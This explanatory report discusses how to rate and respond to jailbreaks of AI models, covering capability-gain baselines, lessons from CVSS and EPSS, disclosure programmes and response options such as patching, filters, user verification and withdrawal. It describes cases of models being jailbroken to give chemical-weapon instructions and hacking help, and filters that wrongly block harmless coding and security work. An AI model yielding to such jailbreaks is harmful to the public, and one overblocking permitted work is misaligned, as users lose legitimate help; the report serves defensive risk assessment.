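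If assessors score capability gain only against today's tools, five companies whose models can all find the same kind of flaw could each rate a jailbreak of their own model as informational, because the other four models can already find it. Marginal risk assessments have the same problem. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes the choice of baseline as an open question that might benefit from a common approach across the industry. Until there is one, an assessor can score capability gain against both today's tools and those available on a fixed date.

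A rating can rise as well as fall. A method scores zero for discoverability while it is secret and gets the full score once somebody posts it. Every rating therefore needs a date, and the assessor should redo the rating when the method leaks or a comparable tool comes out.

### Lessons from rating software flaws

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own rating system. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, writes that it grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, three criteria that closely match axes in Anthropic's draft. Competitors should find it easier to agree on a rating under an industry body's system than under one company's, but they would still be rating their own products.

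Both proposals borrow from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which has rated software flaws from 0 to 10 for nearly two decades. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* supports a similar scale for AI but warns against repeating the mistakes people made with CVSS. CVSS measures how severe a flaw could be, not whether anyone is exploiting it or whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet. One study found that using severity alone to choose which flaws to fix was no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency has since stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS scores.

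A newer system, EPSS, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. An organisation using it can get the same protection with about an eighth of the repair work. A similar forecast for jailbreaks would be useful, but it needs a record of which jailbreaks offenders have used. Providers hold most of that record and publish only selected cases.

The CJS scale avoids one weakness of CVSS, because its first axis compares the jailbreak with existing tools. But the scale leaves out where the model is running. The same jailbreak is far more serious in an agent that can change a bank's live systems than in a chatbot that answers customers' questions. A developer can't know every setting in which customers use its model, so the customers need to assess this part themselves. Resilient Cyber doubts that many will, because few organisations made the equivalent adjustment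 to their CVSS scores.

The article also suggests that an outside organisation should own the scale, possibly the security nonprofit OWASP, which is developing a scoring system for AI flaws. The article's author discloses being a founding member of that project. The argument for independence still holds, because a company that has just launched a product has good reason to call a jailbreak minor, and a competitor that finds one has good reason to call it serious.

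Some earlier scores for jailbreaks ignore uplift. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a programme that pays people for finding flaws in AI models, gives a weight of 25% to the share of companies affected, 15% to the share of models, 30% to the share of harmful subjects and 30% to the quality of the answers. In its worked example, a jailbreak that affects 3 of 5 companies, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, with answers of 80% quality, scores 6.95 out of 10. This score is a good way to decide how many companies need a warning, but it doesn't measure how much harm the jailbreak could do, because accurate answers that anyone could find in a library would score just as well.

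### Getting a finding to the people who can fix it

Nobody can rate a jailbreak until its finder reports it, and finders often have nowhere to report it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, say that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to xAI's safety address, with evidence that it had produced clear instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

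The existing routes for reporting chemical and biological jailbreaks require a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants to discuss a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after the company has fixed it. It is unclear whether a participant could warn another company whose model has the same weakness. The companies also decide how serious each report is, using criteria they don't publish.

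Anthropic's newer programme for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open. Anyone can report without a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, but the programme doesn't pay. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure after the June withdrawal rather than to the severity of the risk. Their explanation is plausible, because a biological jailbreak could be at least as dangerous as a hacking one.

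Reporting arrangements affect the risk itself. A finder who has no private way to report a jailbreak, or who won't sign the required agreement, may post it on social media. Its discoverability score can then go from the lowest to the highest almost immediately, and novices can use a jailbreak that took an expert to find.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house, modelled on one that has handled software flaws since 1988. It would accept reports all year, rate them against a published standard, warn every affected company at once, and let the finder publish after a limited period. Their experience makes their criticism more credible, though Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for many developers and might gain from such a system. The clearing house would also need excellent security, because it would hold the most dangerous working jailbreaks in one place. The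 Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that the Forum's member companies already share collections of jailbreaks with one another, but this doesn't help outside finders or non-member companies.

### Where effort enters the rules

Many developers have published frameworks that tie their safeguards to what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes the usual structure. The developer names the main risks, sets a threshold of dangerous capability for each, tests whether a model has reached it, and adds safeguards if the model could enable serious harm without them.

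METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve such policies, including the 2025 versions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. For biological and chemical weapons, all three defined an important threshold partly by who would gain:

- Anthropic's threshold was a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use such weapons.
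- OpenAI's was one that gave novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what they could do with the tools available in 2021.
- Google DeepMind's was one that gave people with low to medium resources enough help to add to the expected harm on a severe scale.

Because OpenAI's date is fixed, its threshold does not rise as competitors release better models, but under the CJS scale every such release can lower a jailbreak's rating.

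These thresholds concern capability, so a model can reach one however hard it is to misuse. Ease of configuration matters in two other places. The first is capability testing, because a tester who uses a model badly will underestimate what an offender could get from it. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, requires tests to match what realistic misusers could get out of a model. A developer therefore can't rely on plain prompts if offenders would add tools or retrain the model, but needn't assume that a lone novice has the skills of a state laboratory. A novice can still copy an expert's published method, so a realistic misuser can use whatever is already in circulation.

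Effort matters again when the company decides whether its safeguards are strong enough. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a hypothetical developer might follow the EU code. A model reaches one of its hacking thresholds if it can solve, half the time, challenges that would take "a median human expert eight hours". Before releasing such a model, the developer must check the identity of anyone who wants its advanced hacking abilities. The developer must also give independent evaluators access to a version with minimal safeguards and, with some exceptions, repeat the full assessment of its most capable models at least every six months. METR doesn't present these measures as sufficient, and the thresholds are its own illustrations, not requirements of the code.

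The effort needed to configure a model for harm can drop sharply within a day if somebody posts a working method, so six months is a long time between measurements. A company should remeasure the effort whenever a working method is posted, even if the model hasn't changed.

Company frameworks also leave the company to judge its own results. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that they "have weak teeth", because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. In the June withdrawal, by contrast, the government could act within a day, but it had published no threshold from which Anthropic could have known in advance what kind of jailbreak would lead to a withdrawal. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic has since promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release. Disagreements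 should then arise earlier, when fewer people depend on the model, but the two sides will still need a common way to settle them.

### Choosing a response

The main options for responding to a rated finding differ in what they can achieve and in how much they burden people who have done nothing wrong.

| Response | When it makes most sense | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the jailbreak | The provider hosts the model and the method is narrow | Usually small |
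| Widen the filters | Many variations of the method work | More harmless requests blocked |
| Verify users | Honest and harmful requests look alike | Less privacy; some honest people can't qualify |
| Limit access | The gain is large and no fix is ready | Most users lose the model, including defenders |
| Delay release | Defenders need time to prepare | Everyone waits for the benefits |
| Withhold the weights | The model is dangerous once its refusals are gone | Nobody else can run, adapt or fully inspect it |
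| Strengthen outside defences | Other models offer the same help | Little for AI users, but work for everyone who must install fixes or run checks |

#### Patching and wider filters

The June case shows that even a patch can disrupt harmless use. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, passing them to the older Claude Opus 4.8. If weaker models could do everything the jailbreak unlocked, the filter prevented almost no harm, and its main benefit was helping to end the dispute.

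Anthropic had already set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, and calls this a "safety margin". Because of this margin, someone who gets slightly past the filter with a narrow jailbreak is likely to obtain something harmless that the filter was blocking as a precaution. But the margin also blocks ordinary work by security professionals. Anthropic expects to block penetration testing and exploit writing until it can limit such access to people it knows to be legitimate. The Resilient Cyber article reports that the filter also interrupted its author's use of Fable 5 to look for research on jailbreaks.

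A provider that widens a filter should therefore measure both effects, by sending harmful and harmless requests before and after the change. Artificial Analysis does something similar in its safety index, which also tests whether refusals withstand common jailbreak techniques. Suppose a wider filter cuts successful harmful requests from 10 a day to 4 and raises wrongly blocked requests from 2,000 to 8,000. The provider then blocks 1,000 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it stops. That could be justified if the harmful requests are for help with a biological weapon, but not if they are for spam emails.

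Resilient Cyber describes a mathematical proof, published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of safeguards can resist every possible prompt. Filters are still useful, because the proof concerns whether a successful prompt exists, not how long it would take to find one. Raising that time from ten minutes to seven hours stops many people. But the proof does mean that a provider needs a plan for the next jailbreak before it arrives.

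#### Verification and limits on access

Checking who users are works best when a filter can't distinguish honest requests from harmful ones. It lets the provider help a penetration tester without giving the same exploit to everyone. It can't stop someone who steals a verified customer's API key, and it shuts out independent researchers and others who can't provide the required documents.

Verification also makes a narrower response possible in an emergency. The June order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no way to identify them, so every user lost access. If it had been able to check, most American users could have kept the model, though they would have had to prove their nationality to the company.

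Withdrawing a hosted model is drastic but reversible. Whether a provider should do it while engineers prepare a fix depends on the daily benefit of access and the expected damage from misuse. Suppose a model saves its users $2 million a day, and a new jailbreak could lead to an attack that does $1 billion of damage. The benefit equals the expected damage if the jailbreak adds a 1 in 500 chance of such an attack each day. If the added chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected damage is $100,000 a day, so the provider should keep the model online and work on the fix. If it is 1 in 100, the expected damage is $10 million a day, and the provider should take the model down. The time needed for the fix doesn't change the answer, because the benefit and the expected damage both grow with each day.

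If users can get the same help from another model, the added chance of harm is close to zero and withdrawal achieves very little. This is the strongest argument against what happened in June. It is also why the rating has to consider capability gain first. Without it, the cost of finding a jailbreak, such as FAR.AI's average of $58 for Grok 4.5, isn't enough to rate a finding.

#### Delay, weights and outside defences

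Delaying a release gives defenders time to fix their systems before offenders get the new ability. It helps most when defenders use the time and no competitor is about to release an equivalent. If defenders don't get early access, a delay mostly postpones both the harm and the benefits.

The decision whether to withhold a model's weights deserves a stricter test than any other, because a developer can't reverse a release. The test should measure what the model can do after a capable person has removed its refusals and retrained it, as OpenAI's researchers did in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* before publishing gpt-oss. If the retrained model adds little harmful capability beyond that of models people can already download, withholding the weights prevents little harm and deprives researchers and small companies of a model they could study, adapt and run privately.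 If it adds a lot, a later patch won't fix the copies people have already downloaded. A developer that is unsure can offer the model as a hosted service first and publish the weights later.

Once comparable open weights are public, stronger defences outside the model are often the only response that still works against all attackers. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes Firefox attacks that GLM-5.3 built from published fixes. Tightening another company's chatbot wouldn't have prevented these attacks, but shortening the wait between publishing a fix and delivering it would have helped defenders whichever model the attacker used. Screening orders for genetic material also helps regardless of the model. These defences take longer to build and cost money, so they are a poor response to a jailbreak that offenders are using today.

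Providers can also combine these options. For a severe jailbreak of a hosted model, a provider might suspend one dangerous function for a few days, patch the jailbreak, and then restore the function for verified users first. Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, and to have staff watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

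### What a sound assessment states

Whoever makes the decision needs enough information to check the rating and to notice when it goes out of date. A sound assessment states:

- the exact model, the date, the type of access and which safeguards were on;
- every route the testers tried, with their skill, hours and spending, including the attempts that failed;
- whether a working method or an altered copy is already public, and how much effort it takes to reuse;
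- the threat actor in question, and how much better that person does with the configured model, with a range of uncertainty;
- the baseline, both as it stands today and at a fixed earlier date;
- which parts of the risk estimate somebody measured and which are guesses;
- who carried out the assessment, and what they stand to gain from the result;
- the recommended response, its cost to legitimate users, and what would trigger a new assessment.
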